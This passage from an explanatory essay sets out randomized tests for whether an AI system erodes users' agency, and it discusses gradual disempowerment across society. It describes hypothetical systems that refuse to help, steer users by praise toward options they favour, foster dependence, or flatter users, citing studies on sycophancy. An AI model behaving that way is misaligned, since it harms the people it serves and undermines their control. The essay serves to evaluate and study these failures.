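4. Assign people at random to work with or without the system, and give them different goals. If they do no better with it, it may be refusing to help or helping badly. If their results no longer depend on their goals, it may be manipulating them.

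5. Take the system away and test people again, both immediately and some weeks later. If they do worse than people who never had it, they have become dependent on it.

6. Record people's own goals before they use the system, after they use it and after a break. Goals change anyway, so the warning sign is that users' goals move towards what the system favours more than the control group's do.

The fourth step can detect manipulation that leaves every option formally open. Suppose 300 people enter the unreliable hall, and the evaluator asks 100 of them to reach each room. Without a robot, 80 in each group succeed. A robot that keeps praising A might raise this to 95 in the group asked to reach A but cut it to 40 in each of the other two, so the overall success rate falls from 80% to 58%. The doors work as before, and the people who end up in A may say they are happy there. People may hold assigned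 goals less firmly than their own, which would exaggerate the effect. Repeating the test with goals that participants wrote down in advance would help check for this.

A system that refuses every request would do well on the last two steps, since nobody would depend on it or change their goals because of it. Those results count in a system's favour only if people could do more while using it.

The hardest failure to identify is a system changing people's goals. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI about personal dilemmas changed how people approached their close relationships. When people had a choice, most preferred the sycophantic AI because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better. This is evidence that a system can change what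 people look for in others, but the study did not directly test whether it changes their goals.

A change of goal may also come from learning something. The evaluator can measure how well people could achieve both their old goals and their new ones. The evaluator can also have someone other than the system explain to them how their goals changed and ask whether they endorse the change. The type of decision matters too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that AI advice made people's choices more alike, which is an improvement when there is a right answer but could be a warning sign in matters of taste.

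*ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting several measures of agency instead of a single score, and suggests asking users whether they can explain why the system made a recommendation and what the alternatives were. Not every product needs the full procedure. The paper would require a low-risk scheduling assistant to obtain consent and make its actions easy to reverse, but would require only a light check of whether users' own skills were growing.

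### What tests of single users miss

A system could pass all these tests and still contribute to making people across society less able to decide. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if each AI system did what its users asked.

Firms and governments respond to people partly because people choose what to buy and whom to vote for, but also because firms and governments need their work. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, firms and governments lose less by ignoring people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive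 to them.

Competition makes the change hard to resist, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. Redistribution could replace lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of many local decisions to delegate, which are often rational for whoever makes them. People could keep the vote while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

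A randomized trial can't detect a loss that AI causes across a whole society, because the loss affects both groups. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI assistant to 500 of 1,000 workers, and those 500 produce more and earn more. If the spread of AI has meanwhile halved every worker's bargaining power, the trial would show only the gains in output and pay, because workers with and without the assistant lost bargaining power alike.

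The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and its conclusion depends on AI replacing people's work instead of making it more valuable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become. These figures could give early warning, but they don't directly measure people's ability to decide. AI could produce most of a country's wealth while voters kept firm control of how the country used it.

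A more direct test would check whether outcomes still depend on what people want. When public opinion on an issue changes, researchers could record how often policy changes to match, and whether that happens less often as governments rely more on AI. This applies the test with different goals in the hall to a whole country, and it has the same weakness. If AI systems had shaped public opinion as well as policy, the two would match closely even though people had little influence over either.
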